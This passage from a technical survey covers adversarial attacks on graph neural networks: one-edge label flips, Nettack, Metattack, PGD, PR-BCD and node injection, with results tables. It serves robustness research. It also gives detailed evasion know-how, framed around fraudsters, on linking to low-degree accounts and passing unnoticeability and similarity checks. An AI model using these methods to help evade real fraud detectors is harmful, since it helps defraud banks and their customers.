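The breakdown point does not reflect this protection. It is 1/5 for the small account and 1/21 for the large one, which would suggest that the better-connected account is more fragile. This is because the measure allows a bad input of any size, and one infinite score ruins a mean over 20 inputs as surely as a mean over four. The breakdown point shows that a mean does not limit the damage, but it does not measure how many edges a real attacker would need.

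### Every possible edge, one at a time

To find out how often one edge is enough, Chen and colleagues trained a two-layer GCN on Cora and on Citeseer, another citation network. They then fixed its weights and, for each node, tried every possible change to a single edge at that node to see whether its predicted class changed. Trying every change guarantees finding the best one, which most attacks may miss.

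Adding one edge could change the prediction for 79.57% of nodes in Cora and 84.66% in Citeseer, while deleting one could do so for only 14.26% and 13.77%. Allowing either kind of change gave the same totals as allowing additions alone, so every node whose prediction could be changed by a deletion could also be changed by an addition. Even some apparently secure nodes were vulnerable. For example, a single edge changed the label of a node in Cora that had a degree of 12 and shared its class with every node within two steps.

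These percentages are for the most damaging edge available. The version of Cora in this test has 2,485 nodes, so an attacker could choose among nearly 2,500 new neighbours for each target. Randomly chosen edges do much less damage. Zügner and colleagues linked targets in Cora-ML to random nodes of other classes, adding at most as many edges as the target's degree plus two, and retrained the GCN. It labelled 61% of the targets correctly, compared with 90% on the clean graph and 1% after their optimised attack.

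The exhaustive test also counted every changed prediction, including those that were already wrong, so the share of correct predictions that one edge can change may be somewhat different. Both graphs are also sparse. A node in this version of Cora has about four edges on average, close to the number for the small account in the example.

### Why adding beats deleting

Deleting edges from the example account cannot flip its label. Removing the neighbour at 0.8 lowers the mean to about 0.27. Removing the neighbour at 0.6 as well leaves only the account's own 0.4 and the −0.2, which average 0.1. After any deletion, the mean is still taken over values that were already there, and the self-loop keeps the account's own score among them. An added edge can bring in a value far outside the old range, and Chen and colleagues say this is why adding edges is a stronger attack than deleting them.

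The attacker also has far more edges to choose from when adding than when deleting. A typical node in Cora has about four edges to delete and more than 2,400 to add. The exhaustive test does not show how much of the gap comes from this wider choice and how much from the arithmetic of the mean.

For a payment fraudster, the stronger kind of change is also the easier one.

### Damage that passes through a neighbour

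Pooling happens more than once, so an attacker can also affect a node without changing its edges. Suppose the four scores in the example are the results of a first round of pooling, and each neighbour's score is the mean of three inputs. The attacker links the neighbour whose score is 0.8 to a node with a value of −2.4. This neighbour's inputs summed to 2.4, so its new score is (2.4 − 2.4)/4 = 0. In the second round, the target account's mean falls from 0.4 to 0.2.

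The account keeps its label, but the error has reached it through a neighbour. If the attacker does the same to the neighbour at 0.6, the account's mean drops to about 0.01. A third link, to the neighbour at −0.2, brings it to −0.125 and flips the label. Flipping the label takes three indirect links instead of one direct link because each neighbour's genuine inputs dilute the false one before it reaches the account. Chen and colleagues call this spread of error through neighbours a cascading failure.

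Indirect attacks, which leave the target node itself unchanged, were also weaker than direct attacks in experiments. Zügner and colleagues picked five of each target's neighbours at random and changed only those nodes. After retraining, the GCN still labelled 67% of targets in Cora-ML correctly, compared with 1% when the attacker could change the target itself. Chen and colleagues tested budgets of one to five edges and added up the accuracy at each budget multiplied by the number of edges, so a perfect model would score 15. On Cora, the GCN scored 9.50 against indirect attacks and 2.05 against direct ones.

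Both possibilities raised in 2018 are real. False information spreads through the graph, and pooling weakens it on the way. But pooling gives little protection when the attacker can link directly to a node with few neighbours.

### The assumption that neighbours agree

Averaging over neighbours misleads a classifier only if the classifier treats neighbours as evidence of a node's class. A GCN learns to do this when it is trained on a homophilous graph, where linked nodes usually share a class. *How does Heterophily Impact the Robustness of Graph Neural Networks?* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2022) proves, for a simplified two-layer GNN without the ReLU step, that a single change to the links of a homophilous graph can hurt the target's prediction only if it increases heterophily. The attacker must add a link to a node of another class or remove a link to a node of the same class. The proof assumes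 that the features point to the right class with some noise and that nearby nodes all have the same degree.

They then ran Zügner and colleagues' attack on five real graphs, including the social network FB100 and the patent network Snap. They allowed one change per target and examined the changes that worked.

| Graph | Edge homophily | Effective changes that added an edge (%) | Increased heterophily, by true class (%) | Increased heterophily, by predicted class (%) |
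|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 0.804 | 99.33 | 100 | 100 |
| Pubmed | 0.802 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Citeseer | 0.736 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| FB100 | 0.531 | 100 | 50 | 100 |
| Snap | 0.134 | 100 | 64.71 | 100 |

The last two rows distinguish the nodes' true classes from those the model predicts. On FB100, half of the effective new edges joined two nodes that belonged to the same class but that the GCN had assigned to different ones. For a fraudster, this means that the useful contact is an account that the model classifies as legitimate, even if it belongs to another fraudster. However, the attack chooses edges by their effect on a GCN-like surrogate, so we would expect its choices to follow a GCN's predictions. Also, the Snap figure comes from only 51 successful attacks.

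An added edge is harmful when it contradicts the pattern the model has learned, and such an edge does not always increase heterophily. Zhu and colleagues also proved that in a strongly heterophilous graph, where the model has learned that neighbours usually belong to other classes, an attacker can gain by reducing heterophily, for example by linking two nodes of the same class. According to their formula, in a graph with five classes, a target with ten edges and another node with 20, only changes that reduce heterophily help the attacker if fewer than about 8% of each node's neighbours share its class.

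A GCN also gives little weight to a node's own features. If an account has four edges, its own features make up only a fifth of the average in each round. Zhu and colleagues argue that this dilution makes a false neighbour more damaging, and they tested models that process a node's own data separately. Under targeted attacks on Cora, with a budget equal to each target's degree, one such model, GraphSAGE, labelled 36.67% of the targets correctly, compared with 18.33% for a GCN. Another, GPR-GNN, labelled only 21.67% correctly, so dilution explains at most part of the weakness.

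### Why attackers pick poorly connected nodes

The plain mean in the example leaves out the GCN's degree weights, which favour an attacker who uses obscure nodes.

Suppose that each of the account's three original neighbours has three edges. Adding a new link raises the account's own $\tilde d$ (its degree plus one) from 4 to 5, so the account has weight 1/5 and each old neighbour has weight $1/\sqrt{5 \cdot 4}$, or about 0.22. Together they contribute about 0.35. If the new neighbour with −2.4 had one edge before the attack, its $\tilde d$ is now 3 and its weight is $1/\sqrt{5 \cdot 3}$, or about 0.26. It contributes −0.62, so the total falls to −0.27 and the label flips. If the new neighbour had 99 edges before the attack, its weight is only about 0.04, so the total is 0.24 and the label doesn't change.

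Attacks exploit the heavy weight given to low-degree neighbours. On FB100 and Snap, Zhu and colleagues found that nearly all effective changes linked the target to a node of degree one or two, and none used a node with a degree above five. Chance is unlikely to explain this on FB100, where the average node has about 77 edges. On a platform with open registration, an attacker's newly created accounts would be the most heavily weighted neighbours, as long as their features look right.

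Mathematical bounds point the same way. Kenlay, Thanou and Dong (2020), in *On the Stability of Graph Convolutional Neural Networks under Edge Rewiring*, showed that GNNs are stable when an attacker rewires edges between high-degree nodes. The follow-up, *Interpretable Stability Bounds for Spectral Graph Filters* (2021), considers swaps that remove two edges and add two others, leaving every node's degree unchanged. The resulting change in the graph's normalised matrix is at most

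$$\max_u \frac{2 r_u}{\sqrt{d_u\,\delta_u}}$$

where $r_u$ is the number of swaps at node $u$, $d_u$ is its degree, and $\delta_u$ depends on the degrees of its neighbours. One swap among nodes where both quantities are 4 gives a limit of 0.5. If both are 100, the limit is 0.02. *Explainable Graph Representation Learning via Graph Pattern Analysis* (2025) derives a bound for GCNs that classify whole graphs and reaches a similar conclusion, that the model is more stable when the minimum degree is higher. The same bound also loosens as the number of layers grows, because altered edges enter the calculation again in each layer.

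### Labels and retraining

Part of the weakness comes from which nodes are labelled for training. In *Complex Network Effects on the Robustness of Graph Convolutional Networks*, Miller, Chan and Eliassi-Rad (2023) noticed that a GCN was more likely to classify a test node correctly if many of the node's neighbours were in the training set. Most nodes have few such neighbours. If 10% of nodes are labelled at random, a node with four neighbours has about a 66% chance of having no labelled neighbours.

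They tried two other ways to choose the 10% of nodes to label. One labels the best-connected nodes of each class. The other picks one node at a time, always taking the node that links to the most nodes with the fewest labelled neighbours so far. On the graphs that Zügner and colleagues had used, the attacker then often needed two to four times as many changes to succeed at the same rate. Labelling more nodes at random, up to 30%, helped only in some cases.

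The position of the labels therefore seems to matter more than their number, though it is not obvious why. A GCN never takes a neighbour's label as an input when it predicts. Labels affect only the weights, so better-placed training nodes must protect the test nodes by producing different weights. The remedy also assumes that the owner can choose which nodes to label, and a bank that learns about fraud from customers' complaints has much less choice.

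A false edge added before training can also do harm by changing the learned weights. A targeted attack does not need this effect. When Chen and colleagues kept the weights fixed in their exhaustive test, one edge was still enough to change the predicted label of most nodes. Retraining on the altered graph does not repair the damage either, since Zügner and colleagues found that direct attacks still made the retrained GCN misclassify almost every target.

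Tampering with the training data may matter more for a global attack. Zhu and colleagues let an attacker change edges in Cora before training, with the number of changes equal to 20% of the graph's edges. The accuracy of GAT, a GNN that learns how much weight to give each neighbour, fell from 83.72% to 41.70% over the whole test set. The attack changed both the training data and the edges that the model pooled over, so this figure alone does not show how much of the drop came from changes in the model's trained weights.

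### Starting weights and training time

Training starts from random weights, and their size makes a difference. Ennadir, Lutzeyer and colleagues (2025), in *If You Want to Be Robust, Be Wary of Initialization*, derived a limit on how much an attack on the features can change a GCN's output. For $T$ layers, $t$ passes through the training data and an attack of size $\epsilon$, it is

$$\epsilon \prod_{i=1}^{T}\left(2^{t}\,\lVert W_0^{(i)}\rVert + 2^{t+1}\,\lVert W_*^{(i)}\rVert\right)\sum_u \hat w_u$$

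Here $W_0^{(i)}$ is the matrix of starting weights in layer $i$, $W_*^{(i)}$ is the matrix of weights that training approaches, and the double bars denote the size of a matrix. The last sum depends only on the graph. Larger starting weights and longer training both raise the limit. The version for structure attacks includes the product over the layers twice because the altered edges affect every round of pooling.

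The formula alone is a weak argument because after 200 passes, $2^t$ is about $10^{60}$, far more than any real change in the output. Ennadir and colleagues note that a small learning rate allows a much tighter bound, which grows roughly linearly with $t$. But even a tighter upper bound does not prove that an attack can change the output by that much.

Their experiments are better evidence. They trained two-layer GCNs on Cora and Citeseer ten times per setting and let attackers change between 10% and 40% of the edges. Attacks were more successful when the starting weights had a larger variance, with gaps of 5% to 15% at some of the higher percentages of changed edges. As training continued, accuracy on the clean graph rose and levelled off, while accuracy under attack rose and then fell. An owner who uses only clean accuracy to decide when to stop training could therefore train past the point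 where the model is most robust.

An ordinary neural network that classified images of handwritten digits was also sensitive to its starting weights, so this cause is not specific to graphs. But it complicates comparisons between graph models. Ngo and colleagues used each architecture's default starting weights in their benchmark and acknowledge that other starting weights might change robustness, even with the same training otherwise. A small difference in robustness between two models could come partly from their defaults.

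### Why averaging does not cancel a coordinated attack

Averaging over neighbours cancels small errors if the errors are independent. For example, the mean does not change if half of the inputs are 0.5 too high and half are 0.5 too low, but if every input is 0.5 too low, the mean is also 0.5 too low, however many inputs there are.

Mafi and colleagues worked out the GCN's version of this pattern for feature attacks. They removed the ReLU steps, let the attacker change every node's features by any fraction, and looked for the change that moves the outputs furthest. The best attack separates into two parts, which they call the separation principle:

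$$\Delta X^{*} \;\propto\; \begin{pmatrix}\sqrt{\tilde d_1}\\ \vdots\\ \sqrt{\tilde d_N}\end{pmatrix} \mathbf{w}_1^{\top}$$

The column on the left depends only on the graph and sets how much to change each node. A node with 99 edges gets a change five times as large as a node with three, since $\sqrt{100}$ is five times $\sqrt{4}$. The vector $\mathbf{w}_1$ depends only on the learned weights and is the combination of features that they amplify most.

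The graph part partly answers the question from 2018. Multiplying this column by the GCN's mixing matrix $\hat A$ gives the same column, so a perturbation with this shape does not shrink over any number of pooling rounds, while perturbations of other shapes generally do. To test whether both parts were necessary, Mafi and colleagues randomised one at a time. On graphs with continuous features, randomising either part reduced the damage by a factor of four to five.

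Under the principle, an attacker who wants to move the outputs of the whole graph makes the largest feature changes at well-connected nodes, because those changes reach many other nodes. This is compatible with the finding that degree protects a node, since a well-connected node is still hard to mislabel by adding an edge. The principle does not cover added edges. It also assumes the attacker can access every node, which few fraudsters can.

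*Key Principles of Graph Machine Learning* (Abbahaddou, 2025) draws a theoretical link between a GNN's expected robustness and how close its learned weight matrices are to orthonormal. An orthonormal matrix does not stretch some directions more than others, so no direction of perturbation would be especially effective for an attacker.

*PAC-Bayesian Adversarially Robust Generalization for Message Passing Graph Neural Networks* (Liang, Yi and colleagues, 2026) bounds the errors that a model will make on new graphs under attack, but the bound does not explain why one added edge is so effective. It applies to models that classify whole graphs, and it depends on the sizes of the weight matrices and the number of classes. The attacker may replace the edges with any others, so the bound is the same whether the attacker adds one edge or rewires the whole graph.

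Changing a node's representation does not always change its label. The attack in *PEANUT* maximises how far the nodes' representations move. *PEANUT* notes that this movement doesn't affect a prediction if the order of the class scores stays the same, although the attack did cause misclassifications in its experiments. Most of the bounds above limit how far the representation moves, but whether the label changes also depends on the node's margin.

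### How much the average explains

The breakdown point assumes inputs of unlimited size, but real features have limits. In Cora, for example, each feature records only whether a word is present. Chen and colleagues accept that no node has an infinite value but argue that a sufficiently different value is enough. Geisler, Zügner and Günnemann (2020), in *Reliable Graph Neural Networks via Robust Aggregation*, acknowledge the same limit and also use the maxbias curve, which gives the largest possible error for each share of bad inputs. In one attack they examined, outliers had to make up only about 25% of a node's inputs to pull the average outside the region spanned by the genuine inputs.

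Limits on the inputs can change the result of an attack. If no score in the example could go below −1, one new neighbour would leave the account's mean at 0.12 and its label unchanged. The attacker would need two new neighbours to change the label, or nine instead of four for the account with 20 inputs. The breakdown point stays the same in both cases.

A high breakdown point does not guarantee a stable label. Suppose four inputs are −0.1, −0.1, 0.2 and 3, and the attacker adds −0.2. The median falls from 0.05 to −0.1, which flips the label, while the mean stays well above zero. The median usually handles real inputs better than these. When Chen and colleagues replaced the mean with a median and left the rest of the GCN alone, its score against direct attacks on Cora rose from 2.05 to 4.59 out of 15. The mean is therefore one cause of the weakness, but other causes account for much of it.

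GAT pools differently from a GCN but was no safer in Zhu and colleagues' targeted attacks on Cora, where it labelled 13.89% of the targets correctly. This fits the breakdown-point account, because GAT's learned weights are positive and add up to one, so it still takes a weighted mean, which a bad input can move without limit.

DeepWalk's vulnerability is harder to explain because it never averages the neighbours' features. It takes random walks along the edges and gives similar embeddings to nodes that appear close together in the walks. A simple classifier then labels the embeddings. When Zügner and colleagues altered the edges around their target nodes in Cora-ML and retrained DeepWalk, the share of targets it labelled correctly fell from 82% to 2%. They had designed these changes against a simplified GCN, not DeepWalk.

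Edges largely determine how both DeepWalk and a GCN represent a node, and most nodes in these graphs have only a few edges. In Zhu and colleagues' targeted attacks on Citeseer and Snap, a multilayer perceptron, which ignores the edges, was more accurate than every GNN they tested, including those with defences.

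## How does an attack find the few changes that matter?

Chen and colleagues could test every possible edge because they allowed only one change at one node, which leaves fewer than 2,500 options on Cora. With larger budgets, an attack has to find a good combination of changes without testing most of the others. In Cora-ML, which has 2,810 nodes, an attacker who may change five of a target's possible edges has more than $10^{15}$ combinations to choose from. If the five edges can be anywhere in the graph, there are nearly four million pairs of nodes and about $8 \times 10^{30}$ combinations. In a poisoning attack, properly evaluating even one combination requires retraining the model.

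### The search problem

Suppose the target is node $v_0$ and its original class is $c_{old}$. Zügner and colleagues state the attacker's problem as

$$\max_{(A',X')}\;\max_{c\neq c_{old}}\left(\ln Z^*_{v_0,c}-\ln Z^*_{v_0,c_{old}}\right),\quad Z^*=f_{\theta^*}(A',X'),\quad \theta^*=\arg\min_\theta L(\theta;A',X')$$

The bracketed term is the classification margin with its sign reversed, computed from log class probabilities. The attacker succeeds when this term is positive. The altered graph $(A',X')$ must stay within the budget. $f$ is the GNN, $\theta$ is all its weights, and $L$ is the cross-entropy training loss.

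The last term causes most of the difficulty, because every change the attacker considers leads to different weights $\theta^*$. This is a bilevel problem, with one optimisation inside another. An evasion attack involves only the outer optimisation.

Attacks on image classifiers usually follow the gradient, which gives how fast the loss changes as each pixel gets brighter. The attacker then shifts every pixel slightly in the direction that raises the loss. An edge in a graph is either present or absent, so it cannot be shifted slightly. The attacker can still calculate a gradient by treating edges as if they had fractional weights, but this gradient describes the effect of a tiny change in weight and may poorly predict the effect of adding or removing an edge.

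The account from the earlier example shows the problem. Its score is the mean of 0.4, 0.8, 0.6 and −0.2. If a link to the account at −2.4 has weight $w$, the mean becomes

$$\frac{1.6-2.4w}{4+w}$$

The slope at $w=0$ is −0.7, so a linear estimate is that adding a full link would lower the mean from 0.4 to −0.3. This overestimates the effect. The mean falls only to −0.16, because the added weight also enlarges the denominator. For deleting the neighbour at 0.8, the slope underestimates the effect, giving a fall of 0.1 when the real fall is 0.13. The gradient's errors can be worse in a GCN. When Zügner and colleagues plotted gradients against the real change in loss, the two often differed, sometimes even in whether a change would help the attacker.

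### Nettack: score every change, take the best, repeat

Zügner and colleagues' own method, Nettack, avoids both difficulties by attacking a simpler model. Their surrogate is a two-layer GCN without the ReLU step. The two weight matrices then merge into one, and the class scores before the softmax are

$$\hat{A}\hat{A}XW^{(0)}W^{(1)}=\hat{A}^2XW$$

The attacker trains this surrogate once, on the clean graph, and keeps $W$ fixed, so the search no longer includes the inner training problem. The experiment must later test whether the changes still work after retraining.

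With $W$ fixed, $XW$ gives each node fixed class scores, and the target's row of $\hat{A}^2$ sets the weight of each node within two steps in the target's output. Changing an edge alters only those weights. For every edge the attacker may add or remove, Nettack computes the target's exact new margin in the surrogate. It scores each permitted feature change with a gradient, which is exact because the surrogate's output for a given rival class is linear in the features. Nettack then makes the highest-scoring change, whether to an edge or a feature, and repeats the process on the altered graph until it has used up the budget.

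This is a greedy search, and it can miss two changes that do little separately but a lot together. Its advantage is speed. For two different nodes $u$ and $v$, the entry of $\hat{A}^2$ is

$$[\hat A^2]_{uv}=\frac{1}{\sqrt{\tilde d_u\tilde d_v}}\left(\frac{a_{uv}}{\tilde d_u}+\frac{a_{uv}}{\tilde d_v}+\sum_k\frac{a_{uk}a_{kv}}{\tilde d_k}\right)$$

where $a_{uv}$ is 1 if an edge joins the two nodes and the sum runs over the neighbours they share. A new edge between nodes $m$ and $n$ changes no degrees except theirs. The program can therefore subtract the few old terms that involve $m$ or $n$ and add the new ones, which takes the same time for each entry however large the graph is.

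### Two tests of whether a change is noticeable

Nettack turns the two conditions on conspicuous changes into tests, and it discards any change that fails either one.

The first concerns degrees. In many real networks, the share of nodes with degree $x$ falls roughly as $x^{-\alpha}$, a pattern called a power law. Zügner and colleagues fit one such curve to the degrees before and after the attack taken together, then fit a separate curve to each. If separate curves describe the data much better, the attack has changed the distribution. They measure the improvement by

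$$\Lambda=2\left[\,\ell(\text{before})+\ell(\text{after})-\ell(\text{both together})\,\right]$$

where $\ell$ is the log-likelihood of the best-fitting curve, and they allow a change only if $\Lambda$ stays below 0.004. A statistician who wanted ordinary evidence of a difference would set the limit near 3.84. At 0.004, two honest samples from the same power law would fail the test 95% of the time. However, the altered graph is not a fresh sample. It keeps nearly all of the old degrees, so a few well-chosen edges can pass even this strict limit.

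The second test concerns words that do not belong together. Removing a word from a paper is always allowed. To judge an added word $i$, imagine picking one of the paper's existing words at random, and then picking at random one of the words that have ever appeared alongside it. The chance of ending on $i$ is

$$p(i\mid S_u)=\frac{1}{|S_u|}\sum_{j\in S_u}\frac{E_{ij}}{d_j}$$

where $S_u$ is the set of words in the paper, $E_{ij}$ is 1 if words $i$ and $j$ have appeared together, and $d_j$ is the number of words that have appeared with $j$. The chance must exceed half of its highest possible value.

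Suppose a paper contains a specialised word that co-occurs with 10 other words and a common word that co-occurs with 1,000. The highest possible score is $(1/10+1/1000)/2$, or 0.0505, so the limit is half of that, about 0.025. A new word that has appeared with the specialised word but not the common one scores 0.05 and passes, while a new word that has appeared only with the common one scores 0.0005 and fails.

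Without the tests, Nettack's most frequent changes to papers on neural networks included the word "david", which no paper in that class contained. With them, it most often chose words that already occurred there, such as "probabilistic" and "bayesian". The attack still succeeded, and Zügner and colleagues concluded that the restrictions did not hinder it. However, both tests compare statistics, and neither checks whether the target's old label is still correct.

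### What Nettack achieved in 2018

Zügner and colleagues ran their experiments on Cora-ML, Citeseer and PolBlogs, a network of links between political blogs. They split each network's labels at random five times. For each split, they chose 40 targets from the nodes that the surrogate classified correctly: the 10 with the largest margins, the 10 with the smallest, and 20 at random. The number of changes allowed per target was its degree plus two. They retrained the victim model after each attack.

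The table shows the percentage of targets that each model then labelled correctly. CLN, or column network, is another message-passing model. The gradient attack is a standard method from image research, adapted to add or remove whole edges. In the last column, the attacker could change only five of the target's neighbours.

| Network | Model | Clean | Nettack, direct | Gradient attack | Random edges | Nettack, via neighbours |
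|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora-ML | GCN | 90 | 1 | 3 | 61 | 67 |
| Cora-ML | CLN | 84 | 17 | 18 | 52 | 68 |
| Cora-ML | DeepWalk | 82 | 2 | 10 | 46 | 59 |
| Citeseer | GCN | 88 | 2 | 7 | 60 | 62 |
| Citeseer | CLN | 76 | 20 | 23 | 52 | 54 |
| Citeseer | DeepWalk | 71 | 1 | 5 | 38 | 48 |
| PolBlogs | GCN | 93 | 6 | 41 | 36 | 86 |
| PolBlogs | CLN | 92 | 47 | 55 | 56 | 62 |
| PolBlogs | DeepWalk | 63 | 6 | 37 | 30 | 91 |

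The direct attack on a GCN worked on all three networks, although Nettack chose its changes using only the linear surrogate. The attack carried over less well to CLN, which still labelled 47% of the PolBlogs targets correctly. So an attacker doesn't need the victim's exact architecture, but the attack works less well when the surrogate is a poor match.

Against the GCN, exact scoring did only slightly better than the gradient attack on the two citation networks, but much better on PolBlogs. Random edges also harmed the GCN more on PolBlogs than on the other networks, probably because PolBlogs has only two classes. Each random edge joins the target to a blog in the other class, and with a budget of the target's degree plus two, these edges outnumber the original ones. In Cora-ML, which has seven classes, the random edges are spread across six wrong classes.

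DeepWalk's reported accuracy of 63% on the PolBlogs targets in the clean graph may be wrong. Its accuracy rose to 91% after the attack through neighbours, and an attack should not improve accuracy by 28 points. In the 2019 follow-up by two of the same researchers, DeepWalk classified about 95% of the unlabelled blogs in this network correctly.

Zügner and colleagues also broke the results down by degree. After the attack, the retrained GCN correctly labelled 0.3% of targets with one to five edges and 5% of those with 100 or more. High degree seems to offer almost no protection here, but the attack's budget rose with degree, so a blog with 100 links could receive 102 changes.

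One experiment tested how much of the graph an attacker needs to see. Nettack was given only part of the Cora-ML graph, starting with the target's neighbours and working outwards. It trained its surrogate on that part, and its changes were then copied into the full graph. With only 10% of the graph visible, direct attacks still did substantial damage, though they needed more changes than with the full graph. Attacks through neighbours needed about 75% of the graph to be visible.

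### Metattack: spoiling the training

Nettack treats the model's weights as fixed when choosing changes. *Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks via Meta Learning* (Zügner and Günnemann, 2019) introduced Metattack, which drops that assumption and attacks the whole test set instead of one node. Metattack treats the graph as a setting of the training process and calculates how changing the graph would affect the trained model.

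Training is a chain of small steps, $\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t-\alpha\nabla L_{train}(\theta_t;A)$, and the adjacency matrix enters each of them. After $T$ steps, the effect of the edges on the attacker's loss has two parts:

$$\frac{dL_{atk}}{dA}=\frac{\partial L_{atk}}{\partial A}+\frac{\partial L_{atk}}{\partial\theta_T}\cdot\frac{d\theta_T}{dA}$$

An edge affects pooling directly, even when the weights are fixed. It also has an effect through the weights, which Metattack finds by working backwards through all the training steps (100 in the experiments). The result is called a meta-gradient. Metattack adds or removes the whole edge with the highest meta-gradient score, retrains the surrogate from scratch, and repeats.

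The attacker doesn't know the labels of the test nodes, so the loss can't measure real test errors. In the best version of the attack, the attacker predicts those labels with their own model, then looks for changes that make the retrained model disagree with those predictions.

Metattack raised the GCN's error rate on Cora-ML from 16.6% to 24.5% by changing 5% of the edges, or about 400 edges. On Citeseer, changing 5% of the edges raised the error rate from 28.5% to 34.6%, which made the GCN worse than a simple classifier that ignored the edges. A baseline called DICE, which deletes random edges within classes and adds random edges between them, raised the Cora-ML error only to 18.0%, even though it was given every true label. Since 71% of Metattack's changes also added an edge between two classes, most of its advantage over DICE must come from which particular nodes it joins.

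Another experiment tested the effects on the weights and the graph separately. Zügner and Günnemann used Metattack to change 25% of the edges in Cora-ML, then trained one GCN on the clean graph and another on the altered one. The cleanly trained model's accuracy fell only from 85% to 83% on the altered graph. The model trained on the altered graph labelled only about half of the nodes correctly, even on the clean graph. Metattack therefore works almost entirely by producing bad weights, and an owner who found and removed the false edges would still have a damaged model until they retrained it.

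### Projected gradient descent: edges as probabilities

Metattack still uses a gradient to estimate the effect of all-or-nothing changes, such as adding or removing an edge, which introduces errors. *Topology Attack and Defense for Graph Neural Networks* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2019) lets edges take fractional values for most of the search and makes each one either present or absent only at the end.

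Their method, projected gradient descent (PGD), gives every pair of nodes a probability of changing the edge between them, which means adding it if it is absent or deleting it if it is present. The attacker calculates the gradient and moves all the probabilities a small step in the direction that harms the classifier. If their sum then exceeds the budget, the attacker subtracts the same amount from each and sets negative results to zero. This correction is called a projection, which gives the method its name.

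For example, suppose the budget is two changes and four probabilities are 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.4 after a step. They add up to 2.8, so 0.2 is subtracted from each, giving 0.7, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.2, which add up to 2. Because the total is limited, a pair's probability can start high and then fall as others rise. A greedy search can't reverse its earlier choices in this way.

After about 200 steps, the attacker treats each number as the probability of making the corresponding edge change, draws 20 random sets of changes, and keeps the most damaging set that fits the budget. The attack can become less effective at this step, because a graph with fractional edges may fool the model even when no nearby graph with whole edges does.

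With 5% of the edges changed and the GCN's weights fixed, the PGD attack raised the error rate on Cora from 18.2% to 28.0%. A greedy gradient attack reached 25.2% and Metattack 22.7%. The comparison puts Metattack at a disadvantage because it is designed to attack a model that will be retrained. The PGD attack also had access to the GCN's weights, while Metattack works from a surrogate model.

For the retraining case, Xu and colleagues alternated between updating the edges and updating the weights, and got 30.8% on Cora, compared with 29.6% for Metattack. They warned that the weights from this procedure might be poor, which would inflate both figures. In *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?*, Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues (2023) report that the alternating method is weaker than designing an attack on fixed weights and then retraining on the result. They found it more useful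 to combine projected gradient steps with Metattack's meta-gradients, which often beat Metattack itself.

### PR-BCD: graphs with millions of nodes

PGD needs a number for every pair of nodes, so its memory use grows with the square of the number of nodes. An attack takes about 20 gigabytes on Pubmed, which has 19,717 nodes. On Products, a graph of 2.4 million products, the full adjacency matrix alone would take 24 terabytes. Because of this, nearly all the evidence that node classifiers are fragile came from small graphs until 2021.

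*Robustness of Graph Neural Networks at Scale* (Geisler, Schmidt and colleagues, 2021) describes projected randomized block coordinate descent (PR-BCD), which keeps only a random block of node pairs in memory at a time. After a gradient step and a projection within the block, the method replaces pairs whose probability has dropped to zero with new random pairs. If too few reach zero, it replaces the half with the lowest probabilities. Promising edges thus stay in the block while the search samples others. In the last phase, the method stops sampling and fine-tunes the remaining pairs. It never evaluates most of the possible edges, but on small graphs it did about as much damage as full PGD.

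Geisler and colleagues also found that earlier global attacks wasted much of their budget. Cross-entropy keeps growing as a wrong prediction becomes more confident, so an attack that maximises it tends to use changes on nodes that the model already misclassifies. They replaced it with a function that is steepest near a margin of zero and flattens on both sides, which directs the changes to nodes whose predictions are close to flipping. On common datasets, their loss functions could double an attack's strength.

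On Products, changing roughly 2% of the edges reduced a GNN's accuracy to below 60%, about the level of a multilayer perceptron. That is more than a million edges, so the result measures the model's worst case rather than the effect of an attack a seller could carry out.

The attacks on single nodes are closer to a realistic threat. When the number of changed links was limited to a quarter of the target's degree, or two changes for a paper with eight links, PR-BCD flipped the GCN's label for 38% of targets in Cora-ML and 92% in a graph of 169,000 papers from the preprint server arXiv. On Papers100M, which has 111 million papers, the attack succeeded against about 90% of targets with the same relative budget, using an undefended model built for large graphs. The higher success rates on the larger graphs may be partly because these graphs offer far more candidates for a damaging neighbour.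 The results don't suggest that the weakness is limited to toy datasets.

PR-BCD requires the model's weights, and Geisler and colleagues designed it for defenders who want to test their own systems. They tested poisoning by retraining the model on a graph that had been altered for evasion. *Poisoning × Evasion* (2023) later combined PR-BCD's random blocks with gradients computed through training. PR-BCD is approximate, like every method so far, so a better search might flip a label that it fails to flip.

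### Adding nodes instead of changing edges

Injection gives the attacker different choices: how many nodes to add, where to link them, and what features to give them. NIPA, an early method, used reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Graphs* (2020) describes NIPA as adding isolated nodes to the training graph, then repeatedly linking one of them to another node and choosing a label for the added node. TDGIA trains a surrogate model and optimises the new nodes' links and features against it.

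Injected nodes can do at least as much harm as added edges to an undefended linear GNN. *Understanding and Improving Graph Injection Attack by Promoting Unnoticeability* proves this by showing that an attacker who wants to add an edge between nodes $u$ and $v$ can instead inject a new node linked to both, with features chosen so that the prediction for $u$ is the same as it would be with the edge. The attacker can then adjust those features further to make the prediction worse.

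This freedom has a drawback for the attacker. The paper containing the proof shows that each round of optimisation makes the injected node less similar to its target, until it resembles none of the target's real neighbours. A defender can then remove links between dissimilar nodes and lose few genuine ones. On Cora, the best defence of this type classified 85.74% of test nodes correctly on the clean graph and 83.08% after an injection attack, a drop of only 2.66 percentage points.

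The paper therefore adds a homophily constraint. It measures how similar each injected node's features are to the degree-weighted sum of its neighbours' features, and it subtracts a multiple of the average similarity from the loss that the attacker minimises:

$$L_{atk}-\lambda\cdot\frac{1}{|V_{atk}|}\sum_{u\in V_{atk}}h_u$$

Here $V_{atk}$ is the set of injected nodes, $h_u$ is the similarity for node $u$, and $\lambda$ sets how much weight the attacker gives to blending in. With this term, the same attack cut the defence's accuracy on Cora from 83.08% to 52.60%, which is lower than a multilayer perceptron's 61.75%.

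That result applies to defences that rely on similarity. Averaged over all the models in the study, the constraint lowered accuracy on Cora only from 61.09% to 56.63%, and a combination of several defences still reached 77.99%. The constraint also made the attack slightly weaker against an undefended GCN, since a node that blends in can't be as extreme. Whether the constraint helps therefore depends on the type of target model, which the attacker has to guess.

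### How much does an attacker need to know?

Several recent methods try to avoid a requirement of Nettack or PGD. Alom, Ngo and colleagues (2025) noticed that Nettack and similar attacks often link their targets to nodes on the periphery of the network. Their method, *GOttack*, uses this pattern to shorten the search and so needs less computation.

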